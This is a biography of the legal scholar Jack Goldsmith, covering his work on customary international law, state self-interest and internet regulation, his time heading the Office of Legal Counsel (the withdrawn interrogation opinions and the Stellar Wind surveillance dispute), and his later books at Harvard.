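# Jack Goldsmith: A Professional Biography

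## Legal training and early scholarship, 1984–2002

Jack Goldsmith (born 1962) is an American legal scholar and the Learned Hand Professor of Law at Harvard. He writes mainly about presidential power, national security, international law and the internet. Outside universities, he is known chiefly for heading the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) from October 2003 to July 2004 and withdrawing legal opinions that had supported harsh interrogation of terrorism suspects. He was a conservative in good standing when he took the job, and the same administration that appointed him had issued the opinions he withdrew.

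The OLC tells the president and federal agencies what the law allows. Rosen (2007), in *Conscience of a Conservative*, explains that its opinions bind the whole executive branch unless the attorney general or the president reverses them, which rarely happens. They do not bind courts or Congress. But they matter to an official worried about prison, because the Justice Department also brings federal prosecutions, and its prosecutors could hardly charge someone who had relied in good faith on the department's own advice. The office can therefore block a policy or, by approving it, protect the people who carry it out.

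Goldsmith came to that post from academia. His website, *Jack Goldsmith*, lists a bachelor's degree from Washington and Lee University (1984), further degrees from Oxford (1986) and a law degree from Yale (1989). Rosen, who knew him at Yale, remembered him as a conservative who was more pragmatic than ideological, though Goldsmith says he developed "an allergic reaction to Yale's left-wing jurisprudence and political correctness."

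Goldsmith then held three clerkships, jobs in which a young lawyer does research and drafting for a judge. He worked for J. Harvie Wilkinson on a federal court of appeals (1989–90), for Justice Anthony Kennedy at the Supreme Court (1990–91), and for George Aldrich at the Iran–US Claims Tribunal (1991–92), which the two countries set up in The Hague to settle claims from the 1979 revolution and hostage crisis. He then spent two years at Covington & Burling, a Washington law firm, before teaching at the University of Virginia (1994–97) and the University of Chicago (1997–2002).

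The articles that made Goldsmith's name appeared within about two years of each other. They deal with human rights suits, the behavior of states and the internet. In each, he took on scholars who thought that law was outgrowing the nation state, and argued that national governments still had final authority.

### Customary international law in American courts

Customary international law consists of rules that bind countries, even without a treaty, because countries follow them in practice and regard them as obligatory. Examples include the long-standing immunity of ambassadors and the newer ban on torture. By the 1990s, most American courts and scholars who had considered the question treated these rules as federal law. On that view, the rules override state law and bind the president, and federal courts may hear cases that arise under them. Some scholars went further and argued that a new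 customary rule could override an older act of Congress.

Bradley and Goldsmith (1997), in *Customary International Law as Federal Common Law*, named this view the "modern position" and attacked it. Curtis Bradley, another young law professor, was Goldsmith's most frequent co-author in these years. Much of their case was historical. In the nineteenth century federal courts applied a "general common law" that belonged to no particular government and did not override state law. When the Supreme Court wrote in 1900 that international law was "part of our law", Bradley and Goldsmith took it to mean general common law. In 1938, in *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins*, the Court abolished general common law. From then on a rule applied by an American court had to come from a state or from the federal government, so customary international law lost its earlier legal basis. Bradley and Goldsmith argued that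 courts and scholars had since treated it as federal law with very little scrutiny, and that only Congress or a treaty could properly make it federal law.

This mattered a great deal for victims of abuse abroad. In *Filártiga v. Peña-Irala* (1980), a Paraguayan family sued a Paraguayan police official in New York over the torture and death of their seventeen-year-old son. They relied on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets foreigners sue in federal court for wrongs that violate the law of nations. But under the Constitution, federal courts may hear a dispute between two foreigners only if it arises under federal law. The appeals court held that this one did, because the law of nations had always been part of federal common law. Without that premise, suits of this type become, in the article's phrase, "constitutionally suspect". TLB's *Throwback Thursday*, a retrospective on the Transnational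 Litigation Blog, points out that human rights were the real target. Older customary law dealt mostly with what nations owe each other, while the newer kind governs how a nation treats its own people. When the United States ratified human rights treaties, the president and the Senate deliberately limited their domestic effect, and judges who applied the same norms as custom would bypass those limits.

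Harold Koh, a Yale professor who later became the State Department's chief lawyer, replied in the *Harvard Law Review* in May 1998 with "Is International Law Really State Law?" He objected that if customary international law is not federal law, it must be state law, and fifty state court systems could then disagree on questions such as the immunity of a visiting head of government. Koh argued that federal courts had treated the law of nations as a national matter since the founding and that *Erie* had not changed this. In *Federal Courts and the Incorporation of International Law*, Bradley and Goldsmith quoted him calling their work "radical," "utterly mistaken" and "bizarre." They answered that he had the history wrong, conflated the old customary law with the new, and gave federal judges far too broad a power to make law.

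Koh's picture of fifty foreign policies is less alarming than it sounds, because Bradley and Goldsmith never denied that the national government could impose a single rule. A contributor to National Review's legal blog wrote that the two sides differed over who should decide, with Koh favoring federal judges and Bradley and Goldsmith favoring Congress and the president. They disagreed about which rule should apply by default when Congress had not legislated. Because Congress seldom legislates on customary international law, the default decides most cases.

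The Supreme Court took up the Alien Tort Statute in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004). A Mexican doctor had sued after Mexicans working for American drug agents seized him and took him across the border. The Court ruled against him but held that federal judges could allow a few claims under customary international law without a further statute, provided the norm was as widely accepted and as clearly defined as the three Congress had in mind in 1789: piracy, attacks on ambassadors and violations of safe-conducts. Justice Antonin Scalia cited the 1997 article and would have adopted its position, but only three justices took that view.

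*Sosa* allowed a narrow set of human rights suits but did not settle whether custom as such is federal law, and both camps claimed the decision. Bradley, Goldsmith and Moore (2007), in *Sosa, Customary International Law, and the Continuing Relevance of Erie*, argued that it was best read as rejecting the modern position. *Customary International Law and the Question of Legitimacy* (2007), a reply in the same journal's online forum, read the decision as rejecting Bradley and Goldsmith's own argument. The reply is more persuasive on the narrow point, since the majority did let judges enforce some custom that no statute spelled out. But the majority also listed reasons for caution, some of them drawn from *Erie*, and the Court followed that cautious approach in later cases. It cut back suits over conduct abroad in 2013, against foreign corporations in 2018, and against American corporations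 in 2021.

In June 2026 the Court held by six votes to three that judges may not create any new rights to sue under the statute. Members of the Falun Gong spiritual movement had brought the case, accusing the technology company Cisco of helping China to persecute them. The ruling "essentially overturns" *Sosa*, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons' analysis, *Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims* (2026). Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote of the class of claims that *Sosa* had left open: "In truth, this class is a null set" (quoted in Sherman's Associated Press report, *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong*, 2026). Bradley and Goldsmith have thus got most of the practical result they argued for, but their theory has done less well. Whether custom is federal law is a separate question from the right to sue, and TLB noted some four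 years before the Cisco ruling that American courts were still following customary rules on the immunity of foreign officials and treating them as federal common law that binds the states, although no statute or treaty required it.

### Self-interest and the law of nations

Goldsmith's second line of work was about why states follow international law when they do, rather than about American courts. He and Eric Posner, a colleague at Chicago, offered an explanation in "A Theory of Customary International Law" (1999) and extended it to treaties in *The Limits of International Law* (2005). They argued that states pursue their own interests, and that what lawyers call custom is mostly a name for the patterns of behavior that result.

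The book sorts those patterns with four models from game theory. In a coincidence of interest, each state does what it would have done anyway, as when two navies leave each other's fishing boats alone because capturing them is not worth the fuel. In coordination, each state wants to match the other and cares little which rule they follow, such as which side ships pass on. In coercion, a strong state makes a weak one comply. The fourth model, cooperation, is a repeated prisoner's dilemma between the same two states. A worked case shows how much this model can explain without assuming that states feel any legal duty.

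Suppose that two neighbors each decide every year whether to seize the other's fishing boats. The first number in each cell is A's gain and the second is B's. (The figures are only for illustration.)

| | B refrains | B seizes |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A seizes** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they meet only once, A does better by seizing, whatever B does. A gets 5 instead of 3 if B refrains, and 1 instead of 0 if B seizes. B reasons the same way, so both seize and get 1, when they could have had 3 by refraining. The result changes if the game goes on indefinitely, each government values next year's gain at 60 percent of this year's, and each answers a seizure by seizing forever after. Refraining is then worth 3 + 1.8 + 1.08 and so on, or 7.5 in total. Seizing brings 5 now and 1 a year afterward, which is worth 6.5 after the same discounting. Both states therefore refrain,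 and an observer might well report a custom that protects fishing boats.

Then a war breaks out, and A's gain from a seizure rises from 5 to 9. Seizing is now worth 10.5, compared with 7.5 for refraining, so A seizes. On Goldsmith and Posner's account, A had held back because of the payoffs, not because of the "custom". They add that cooperation is much harder among many states than between two, because cheating is harder to monitor and no state wants to take on the burden of punishing it. They therefore doubt that treaties can solve genuinely collective problems.

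Traditional international lawyers object that this leaves out states' sense of legal obligation, without which a custom is by definition not binding. Governments employ lawyers, argue from precedent and sometimes pay compensation as though the obligation were real. Goldsmith and Posner excluded from their model any preference for obeying international law. In his review, *The Promise of International Law*, Guzman (2006), who himself favors rational-choice models, notes that Goldsmith and Posner assume states act only from self-interest but at times write as if they had shown it.

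The book's argument then depends on its historical case studies, which are contested. One is about how Britain and the United States, during the American Civil War, handled the rule that a neutral flag protects enemy goods on board. Guzman quotes the legal historian David Golove, who called the book's account "cherry-picked" and found that custom had played "a surprisingly robust role" in the two countries' disputes. Golove also complained that Goldsmith and Posner had inferred motives from events despite abundant direct evidence of what the decision-makers were thinking. These criticisms are serious because the book claims that custom has no independent influence on what states do, and a single good counterexample defeats a claim that broad.

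Guzman's own criticism stays within the theory. He argues that law can constrain even perfectly selfish states. In the fishing-boat example, if an open breach of a recognized rule makes other governments warier of dealing with A, and this lowers A's payoff by 4, the wartime seizure is again worth 5 and A refrains. The rule has changed A's conduct even though A has acted from self-interest throughout. Guzman also disputes the trade chapter, arguing that in world trade talks a country will give one partner more than it gets back because it gains from others, which is the kind of many-sided cooperation doubted in the book.

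Goldsmith and Posner's pessimism, then, does not follow from their assumptions, but their method has lasted better. *The Limits of International Law* did much to make terms like "defection" and "equilibrium" common in writing about customary law. *Translation of Common Sense*, a later essay on two other scholars' model of customary law, says the exchange would not exist without the 1999 article and the book.

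### Regulating the internet

In the mid-1990s a number of legal writers held that governments could not and should not regulate the internet. David Post, one of the best known, and David Johnson argued in 1996 that online activity has no location and should have its own law. In *Against Cyberanarchy* (1998), Goldsmith called these writers "regulation skeptics" and illustrated their case with an invented Seattle bookseller, Digitalbook.com, which sells a digital copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* to two anonymous e-mail addresses. One buyer lives in Singapore, which in the example bans the book as pornography, and the other lives in London, where the sale infringes a copyright. The seller could not have known where either buyer lived. If it complies with either country's law, it may have to withdraw the book everywhere, so a rule made in Singapore could keep readers in Ohio from buying it.

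Goldsmith answered that none of this was new. In the mid-twentieth century, conflict of laws, the field concerned with whose law governs a dispute with ties to several places, gave up the idea of a single correct answer. London reinsurers who had refused to sell certain cover to American insurers had broken no English law, but the U.S. Supreme Court applied American antitrust law to them because their refusal had effects in the United States. If English law had governed, its effects would have spilled over onto American consumers instead.

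He also distinguished default laws, which parties may contract out of, from mandatory laws such as criminal and securities law, which protect third parties or people from themselves. Online communities can reasonably replace default laws with their own rules. They have a much weaker claim to replace mandatory laws, because the person harmed may never have joined the community. Goldsmith's thesis was narrower than the article's title suggests. He argued that national regulation was feasible and legitimate as a matter of jurisdiction, and took no position on whether it was wise.

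A real case resembling Digitalbook arose two years later, in 2000, when two French anti-racist and Jewish groups sued Yahoo in Paris. French users could see Nazi memorabilia on its American auction site, and French law forbids the display of such objects. Yahoo replied that it could not tell where its visitors were. The judge appointed three experts, who estimated that the company could identify about 70 percent of French users from their internet addresses, and more if it also asked people where they lived. He ordered Yahoo to block French users as best it could or face a fine of 100,000 francs a day. Yahoo had a French subsidiary, so it had something to lose there. It asked a court in California to declare the order unenforceable. In early 2001 it also removed Nazi items from its auctions, but denied that the French ruling was the reason.

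Goldsmith and Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor, opened *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006) with this story. They argued that states rarely need to reach the distant publisher because they can put pressure on what lies within their borders, such as local offices and assets, network providers, banks and users. They added that the internet was acquiring borders partly because people wanted them, since readers and customers in different places prefer different languages, goods and standards of decency.

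Post (2002) had already answered the article in *Against "Against Cyberanarchy"*, in which he thanked Goldsmith for comments on a draft. He mainly argued that rules that work tolerably when a few transactions cross borders may not work when nearly all of them do. A reinsurer knows that it deals with America, whereas someone who puts up a web page deals, in principle, with every country. If effects alone are enough for jurisdiction, every country may claim to govern that page, including many where its author has no say in the laws. Post thought that this strained the idea of government by consent, and that calling the problem familiar did not solve it.

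The Yahoo case supports Goldsmith's view that national control of the internet is feasible, as does much that came later. Sherman reports a 2008 presentation in which Cisco claimed its products could identify more than 90 percent of Falun Gong material on the web. Such filtering is an extreme form of national control. But Yahoo eventually removed the items for everyone, including Americans, which is the spillover the skeptics had warned of. Better location software has since eased the problem for firms that can afford it, but it does not settle whether a country is entitled to govern a foreigner who merely published something its residents can read.

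### The "New Sovereigntists"

By 2000 this work had earned Goldsmith the label of New Sovereigntist. *The New Sovereigntists* (Spiro 2000), a *Foreign Affairs* article by the law professor Peter Spiro, described a group of well-credentialed academics and policy analysts who were making resistance to international law respectable. It named Goldsmith, Bradley, the political scientist Jeremy Rabkin, John Bolton, Robert Bork and John Yoo, a Berkeley law professor who was then Goldsmith's friend. Spiro wrote that they believed the United States could accept the international rules that served it and refuse the rest, "international law a la carte," but he did not call them isolationists.

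Spiro attributed three arguments to them. They held that the new international law is vague and intrudes on domestic affairs, that the bodies which make it are not accountable to American voters, and that the United States has the power, the right and sometimes the constitutional duty to stay out. Goldsmith had illustrated the first argument by asking whether a human rights treaty's ban on discrimination by "status" would extend to age, weight, beauty or intelligence. Spiro replied that "due process" and "equal protection" were just as vague when Americans put them in their Constitution, and that courts had since given them meaning. Spiro called the 1997 article the opening salvo of the campaign, and predicted that economic pressure would make the United States comply with international law whatever its lawyers said.

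Bradley and Goldsmith rejected the label. They answered that international law draws its legitimacy from national consent, and that a nation free to consent is also free to refuse. The label also covered scholars with different concerns. In Spiro's article, Yoo's complaint is that treaties give American executive power to foreign officials. Goldsmith and Bradley wrote mostly about judges, arguing that a court could treat an international custom as federal law only if Congress or a treaty had authorized it.

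## The Pentagon and the Office of Legal Counsel, 2002–2004

Goldsmith's doubts about international courts were welcome in the Bush administration, which was then working out how to hold, question and try terrorism suspects. In September 2002 he took leave from Chicago to advise William Haynes, the Defense Department's general counsel, and he stayed until June 2003. In late September 2002 he went with Haynes and other senior appointees to see detainees at Guantánamo Bay, Norfolk and Charleston. Rosen describes a memo in which Goldsmith warned Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld that prosecutors at the International Criminal Court might indict American officials over the war on terror, a threat Goldsmith called "the judicialization of international politics." In his next job, he found that officials also feared American prosecutors.

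The OLC needed a new head after Jay Bybee left in March 2003. Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, wanted Yoo, who had handled national security as Bybee's deputy. Attorney General John Ashcroft thought Yoo was too close to the White House and proposed his own adviser, Adam Ciongoli, whom Gonzales thought too close to Ashcroft. Goldsmith was the compromise. The Justice Department Office of Professional Responsibility's *Investigation into the Office of Legal Counsel's Memoranda* (2009) gives this account, and both Gonzales and Ciongoli confirmed its outline. According to Rosen, Yoo himself recommended Goldsmith. Goldsmith told the office's investigators that he was not sure who had recommended him, but guessed it was Yoo or Haynes.

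Goldsmith recalled talking in his White House interview about the dangers of international law and the importance of military commissions. He took office on October 6, 2003. Until then a small group that called itself the "war council" had made the main legal decisions about terrorism. Its members were Gonzales, Haynes, Yoo and David Addington, the counsel to Vice President Dick Cheney.

### The "advance pardon"

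Laws against torture, war crimes and unauthorized wiretapping carry prison terms, and it is often unclear exactly what they forbid. An official whose actions are approved in an OLC opinion is unlikely to be prosecuted under them, even if a later administration reads the law differently. In his 2007 memoir, *The Terror Presidency*, Goldsmith described this protection as, in effect, "an advance pardon". CIA officials called one such opinion their "golden shield".

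Unlike a pardon, which is final, an OLC opinion covers only the facts the office considered, and a later head of the office can withdraw it. In August 2002, the OLC approved waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a bound prisoner's covered face so that he feels he is drowning, on the understanding that they would not repeat it many times. By July 2003, a CIA briefing slide listed 119 applications to one prisoner, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed. According to a CIA record in the Office of Professional Responsibility's report, agency lawyers and Gonzales agreed at a meeting that June that the repeated use was lawful, even if it might fall outside the opinion's "safe harbor". Anyone relying on such an opinion had good reason to fear that a new head of the OLC would reexamine it.

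### Who the Fourth Geneva Convention protects

Gonzales called with the first assignment a few hours after Goldsmith took office. The White House wanted to know within days whether the Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians in wartime and under occupation, covered terrorists and insurgents in Iraq. The answer mattered because the convention forbids coercing "protected persons" to get information or deporting them from occupied territory.

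Goldsmith concluded, as lawyers at several other agencies had, that the Fourth Geneva Convention protected all Iraqi civilians, including those who were terrorists or insurgents. Ashcroft accepted this. On the way to the White House, Goldsmith recalls, his deputy Patrick Philbin warned him that Gonzales and Addington would be furious because they had "never been told no." Addington reportedly answered, "The president has already decided that terrorists do not receive Geneva Convention protections." Goldsmith replied, without persuading Addington, that he agreed with the president's decision but that it concerned the Third Convention, on prisoners of war, and the Fourth was a different treaty with a different test.

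The dialogue comes from Goldsmith, who told Rosen that he had checked his memory of such meetings with another participant or with someone he had told soon afterward. Addington and Philbin declined to comment. The CIA had taken an Iraqi prisoner named Rashul abroad for interrogation. According to an opinion article reprinted by Global Policy Forum, the agency promptly returned him to Iraq in response to the ruling, and the CIA and Gonzales then asked for a fuller opinion.

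Goldsmith's formal answer, the U.S. Department of Justice's *"Protected Person" Status in Occupied Iraq Under the Fourth Geneva Convention* (2004), is dated March 18, 2004. It maintained that the convention governed the occupation but did not protect al Qaeda operatives who were neither citizens nor permanent residents of Iraq. Al Qaeda is not a state and cannot sign the treaty, so the convention did not govern the wider American conflict with it. Whether the convention protected al Qaeda members who fought inside an occupied country, where it did apply, was a harder question. Goldsmith resolved it partly on the principle that the convention's benefits are tied to its burdens, and partly by reading the convention as mainly concerned with a country's citizens and permanent residents.

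An OLC draft dated the next day allowed the CIA to take even Iraqis abroad for interrogation for a "brief but not indefinite period," according to NBC News' October 2004 report *Detainees secretly taken out of Iraq*. Article 49 of the convention prohibits forcible transfers of protected persons "regardless of their motive," and specialists in international law told the reporter that the practice violated it. One unnamed intelligence official said the CIA had used the draft to support moving as many as a dozen detainees. The document was a draft, and the claim about its use rests on that one official. Still, it shows that the October ruling might have done little for prisoners, because Goldsmith's office was preparing to narrow the protection given to the people he had insisted the convention covered.

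Goldsmith wrote two more papers on the subject in his last weeks in office. In a June 23, 2004, letter to the CIA, Goldsmith (2004) confirmed earlier oral advice that a man who had been fighting for Abu Musab al-Zarqawi's terrorist network was not a protected person. On July 16, in *Voluntary Departure from Occupied Territory*, Goldsmith (2004) recorded his advice to the Pentagon from the previous fall that Article 49 did not prevent a protected person from leaving Iraq voluntarily. Of all these papers, the March 19 draft is the hardest to reconcile with the treaty's text.

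### The interrogation opinions

Two OLC opinions, widely known as the "torture memos", had set the legal limits on interrogation. Yoo was the main author of both. Bybee signed the first on August 1, 2002. Yoo signed the second, which covered military interrogations, on March 14, 2003, and addressed it to Haynes, for whom Goldsmith was then working.

Federal law defines torture as an act specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering. The August opinion said that physical pain was severe only if it was "equivalent in intensity to the pain accompanying serious physical injury, such as organ failure," or even death. Yoo and Bybee took this standard from statutes about medical benefits, which use the words "severe pain" but do not define them. The opinion also concluded that any attempt by Congress to regulate the interrogation of battlefield detainees would violate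 the president's constitutional authority over the armed forces as commander in chief. It suggested that an interrogator who broke the law might escape punishment by pleading necessity or self-defense.

Goldsmith first read the March 2003 opinion in December 2003, after problems in Yoo's surveillance opinions had led him to ask Philbin for any others that might be faulty. He saw it as a "blank check" for the Pentagon to invent new techniques and approve them itself. At his request, his principal deputy, Steven Bradbury, drafted a replacement in June and July 2004, and footnotes in the drafts record Goldsmith's detailed objections. One is that treatment can cause severe pain without threatening life or any organ. Another is that the Constitution expressly lets Congress punish offenses against the law of nations, so Congress must have some say over wartime interrogation. Yoo had not weighed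 the leading case on conflicts between the president and Congress, *Youngstown* (1952), in which the Supreme Court rejected President Truman's wartime seizure of the steel mills. He had also concluded that the torture statute did not apply to the military in wartime, although the OLC had said the opposite a year earlier.

Goldsmith objected to the reasoning and to what it might permit next, but this did not mean that the techniques in use were illegal. Others objected too, including Bush appointees. Bradbury told the Office of Professional Responsibility that Yoo's idea of the commander-in-chief power was "not a mainstream view", and Daniel Levin, who followed Goldsmith at the OLC, remembered his first reaction to the August opinion as "this is insane, who wrote this?"

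In late December 2003 Goldsmith telephoned Haynes and told him that the Pentagon could no longer rely on the March opinion. The military could keep using its uncontroversial techniques, but it had to consult the OLC before adopting new ones or using any of the four that needed Rumsfeld's personal approval. Philbin later said he had already asked for a warning to go to Haynes that summer, but Haynes told Goldsmith he had heard nothing about it. Goldsmith did not tell the White House what he had done. He explains in his memoir, in a passage quoted in Patashnik's *A Dysfunctional Administration*, that consulting Gonzales and especially Addington "would make it much harder to fix the opinions."

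In March 2004 the Pentagon asked to use one of the four restricted techniques. On March 13 Goldsmith and Philbin visited Deputy Attorney General James Comey at his home and persuaded him that the opinion needed a formal replacement. But on April 23 Goldsmith approved all four techniques, which were a good-cop-bad-cop routine, insults to a prisoner's pride, rewards or the loss of privileges, and up to thirty days of isolation.

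He left the August opinion in place for another six months. He told Rosen that it was the legal foundation of the CIA's program, which came much closer to the legal limit than anything the Pentagon was doing, and that he had no time to write a replacement. The delay is open to criticism because, by his own account, he had decided in December that he could not stand behind the opinion. In May, the CIA's inspector general reported that the agency's waterboarding bore little resemblance to the military training exercise on which the approval had relied. Goldsmith recommended on May 27 that the agency suspend waterboarding. George Tenet, the agency's director, had suspended all the harsh techniques three days earlier.

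The August opinion then leaked to the press, which described it on June 7 and 8, 2004. The *Washington Post* published the text on June 13. The White House asked Goldsmith whether he could reaffirm the opinion, but he could not, because its reasoning was essentially the same as the March opinion's.

Goldsmith has said that he withdrew the opinion and resigned on the same day so that the White House could not overrule him without appearing to have driven him out. Harvard Law School's profile of him repeats this. According to the ethics report, however, he told Ashcroft of his decision on June 15 and submitted his resignation on June 16. He told the White House counsel's office about the withdrawal later that week, and on June 22 he, Comey and Philbin explained it anonymously to reporters. The one-day gap is consistent with his explanation, because he had resigned before the White House learned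 of the withdrawal. He had planned to leave on August 6 but left on July 17, when it was clear that he could not finish the replacement opinions in time.

Shortly before Goldsmith resigned, by his account, Addington took from his jacket a card listing the opinions Goldsmith had withdrawn and asked which of the rest he still stood by. Goldsmith says he withdrew more opinions than any of his predecessors. He also remembers Gonzales telling him at their farewell, "I guess those opinions really were as bad as you said."

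Goldsmith did not withdraw the classified companion to the August opinion, issued the same day, which approved ten specific CIA techniques. He thought it was narrow and cautious, unlike the sweeping opinion it accompanied. On July 7, he told the CIA in writing that it could use nine of the ten techniques, all but the waterboard, on a newly captured prisoner named Janat Gul, subject to the limits in the classified opinion. A month later Levin approved the waterboard for Gul as well, calling it "a close and difficult question", though the CIA reportedly never used it on him.

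Yoo told Rosen that the withdrawal was "elevating form over substance" and that, as he understood it, no technique had changed. In a formal reply to the ethics report, *Response to the U.S. Department of Justice Office of Professional Responsibility*, Yoo's lawyer, Estrada (2009), wrote that every later OLC opinion on the matter had confirmed each technique as lawful until the Obama administration withdrew those opinions.

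Yoo's reply is largely right about the list of techniques, but it overlooks a change in procedure. The CIA had been applying the classified opinion to new prisoners without asking again, and it had also relied on an unsigned list of "bullet points" declaring the whole program legal. On June 10, 2004, Goldsmith refused to treat that list as an OLC opinion. The Office of Professional Responsibility found that, from then on, the CIA appears to have sought written approval when it wanted to use the techniques. The government had also lost the legal theory it could have used to approve harsher techniques. Levin's public replacement of December 30, 2004 rejected the organ-failure standard and left out the sections on presidential power and criminal defenses.

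The ethics office concluded in July 2009 that Yoo and Bybee had committed professional misconduct. David Margolis, a senior career official at the department, overruled it. In *Memorandum of Decision Regarding the Objections to the Findings of Professional Misconduct*, Margolis (2010) reasoned that misconduct means breaking a known and unambiguous duty, and that the investigators had not identified one. He therefore refused to refer the two men to their state bars, but said he was not endorsing their legal work. His decision settled whether they should face discipline but did not rebut Goldsmith's criticism of the opinions.

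### Stellar Wind

The surveillance dispute was more urgent, and it is better documented because several participants took notes. In October 2001, President Bush authorized a program code-named Stellar Wind. It let the National Security Agency (NSA) intercept calls and e-mails without a warrant when one party was outside the United States and one had suspected links to al Qaeda. The agency also collected phone and internet records in bulk. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) makes it a crime to conduct electronic surveillance of this kind except as a statute allows, and normally requires an order from a special court.

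Yoo had been the only OLC lawyer with access to the program. He argued that FISA could not restrict the president's power to protect national security and that Congress had not clearly meant it to apply in such cases. Goldsmith and Philbin found a section of the act that he had not mentioned, which permits warrantless surveillance for fifteen days after Congress declares war. This suggested that Congress meant the act to apply in wartime. They also found that Yoo had not accurately described some of the NSA's activities, so his opinions could not show that those activities were legal.

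Goldsmith and Philbin looked for a better argument in the Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF), the 2001 statute approving force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks. They thought it could justify the targeted wiretaps but not everything else. For years the government kept secret what the statute did not cover, but later disclosures pointed to the bulk collection of internet records. On March 6, 2004, they told Gonzales and Addington that certain activities had to stop. Three days later Gonzales asked for a thirty-day extension, and Goldsmith refused to recommend it. According to Comey, Cheney warned him at another meeting that day that thousands of lives were at risk.

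Ashcroft was by then in intensive care with pancreatitis, and Comey was acting attorney general. On the evening of March 10, Gonzales and Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, went to the hospital with an authorization for Ashcroft to sign. Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin got there first. According to Comey's testimony, Ashcroft told the visitors his legal objections, then said they did not matter because he was not the attorney general, and pointed to Comey. Goldsmith remembers that Ashcroft spoke for about two minutes, and that afterward he was sure Ashcroft would die. He also remembers Ashcroft's wife sticking out her tongue at Gonzales and Card as they left. The log of Ashcroft's security detail shows the two men in the room from 7:35 to 7:40, which fits both accounts.

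Bush renewed the program the next morning on Gonzales's signature alone, asserting that his power as commander in chief overrode FISA. Goldsmith drafted a resignation letter, one of three he wrote in the job, citing the "shoddiness" of the earlier legal work and the "shameful" hospital visit. Comey and Robert Mueller, the FBI director, prepared to resign too. On March 12, after both men had spoken to him, Bush told Mueller to work out the legal problems with Comey. That same day Goldsmith advised Comey in writing that the president's judgment that the program was lawful bound the whole executive branch, including Comey. The lawyers could refuse to endorse the program but not shut it down. On March 17 Bush ended or changed the activities they had objected to.

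Goldsmith then wrote a legal basis for what remained. He and Philbin completed the 108-page memo, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Review of the Legality of the STELLAR WIND Program* (2004), on May 6, 2004. According to a summary by the Knight Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, the memo concluded that the program complied with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. It also concluded that the program might violate parts of FISA, but that the AUMF was broad enough to suggest that FISA should not apply, and that if FISA did block the program, it was unconstitutional. Goldsmith wrote that once a foreign attack has drawn the country into armed conflict, a president who finds such wiretaps essential to its defense has "an authority that Congress cannot curtail."

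Goldsmith could refuse in March and approve in May partly because the program had changed. He also relied more on what Congress had done, arguing first that it had given permission, whereas Yoo had argued that it could not stop the president. Goldsmith's constitutional argument was narrower too, since it depended on a foreign attack and on surveillance of the enemy.

According to a Justice Department inspector general's report quoted by the national security blog emptywheel (2015), the OLC looks for the "best view of the law" when the government is considering a new action, but when a program is already running, it asks only whether reasonable arguments support continuing it. Goldsmith told the inspector general that this second situation almost never arises, because the pressure to say yes to the president would always lower the standard of review. Emptywheel counters that such cases soon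 became common.

The May memo is still open to the objection that he and Philbin had raised against Yoo. Congress allowed fifteen days of wiretapping without warrants after a declaration of war, and it is hard to see how a resolution that never mentions wiretapping could allow it indefinitely. If the resolution did not authorize the program, its legality depends on the memo's constitutional argument, which is close to Yoo's original position because it relies on a presidential power that Congress cannot limit.

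Goldsmith did not think of himself as a civil libertarian. He shared the fear that FISA might prevent useful wiretaps, and he told Rosen that he and the White House had disagreed "about means, not ends." He remembers Addington saying in February 2004 that they were "one bomb away from getting rid of that obnoxious court." Another time, he says, Addington told him that if he ruled against the president, "the blood of the hundred thousand people who die in the next attack" would be on his hands. Early in 2004 Goldsmith suggested asking Congress to approve the detention of enemy combatants, which would make the Supreme Court less likely to strike down the detentions. Addington rejected the idea. Goldsmith raised it again that summer, without success, after the Court had upheld the detention power in *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* but limited its use against citizens.

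On July 16, the day before Goldsmith left, the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) sent Ashcroft a second surveillance memo, *STELLAR WIND* (2004), on what *Hamdi* meant for the program. According to emptywheel's *Executive Still Hiding Its Phone Dragnet Self-Authorization* (2014), the May memo also supported collecting Americans' phone records in bulk on the president's authority alone, and the acting head of the OLC acknowledged to Senator Ron Wyden that it was still in force almost ten years later.

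## Harvard and the books on presidential power, 2004 to the present

Goldsmith went straight from the Justice Department to a tenured post at Harvard Law School. More than 80 percent of the law faculty had voted for him in the spring of 2004, while he was still running the OLC, according to Hemel's *Reports*, a January 2005 article in the student newspaper, the *Harvard Crimson*. By the time he arrived that fall, the August 2002 interrogation opinion was notorious, and some of his new colleagues assumed he had helped write it. Elizabeth Bartholet, a professor of public interest law, said the faculty was "seriously at fault" for not asking, before it appointed him, whether he had given advice that justified torture.

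Goldsmith said almost nothing in his own defense. He later told Rosen that those weeks were "a nightmare". Around the new year, *Newsweek* and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he had objected to the August opinion and withdrawn it. This did not persuade Bartholet, who answered that nothing in the *Newsweek* article showed he had kept clear of the problematic advice. Her wider question about his work at the OLC was fair, because in his last weeks there he had approved most of the CIA's harsh techniques for use on one prisoner.

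He has stayed at Harvard since, first in the Henry L. Shattuck chair and now in the Learned Hand chair. He has also held fellowships at the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford, and then at the American Enterprise Institute in Washington.

### *The Terror Presidency*

Goldsmith kept quiet about his time in government for three years, until he published *The Terror Presidency* in September 2007. He had meant to leave the surveillance dispute out of it. But shortly before he finished the manuscript, FBI agents in Cambridge handed him a subpoena to testify about who had leaked the wiretapping program to the *New York Times*. He discussed parts of the program with them in the middle of Harvard Square, and decided he could discuss the same parts in the book.

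Goldsmith argues that Bush's lawyers weakened the presidency while trying to strengthen it. They treated power as a legal entitlement, so asking Congress for anything looked like an admission that the president needed its approval. Goldsmith thought that a president's power in a long conflict depends mostly on persuading other people. His models were Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt, who also stretched the law in wartime but explained themselves to the public and worked with Congress.

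His best example is detention. Before and after the *Hamdi* decision, Goldsmith had urged the White House, without success, to ask Congress to approve the detention program. *The Man Behind the Torture* (Cole, 2007) quotes Addington's reply from the book: "Why are you trying to give away the President's power?"

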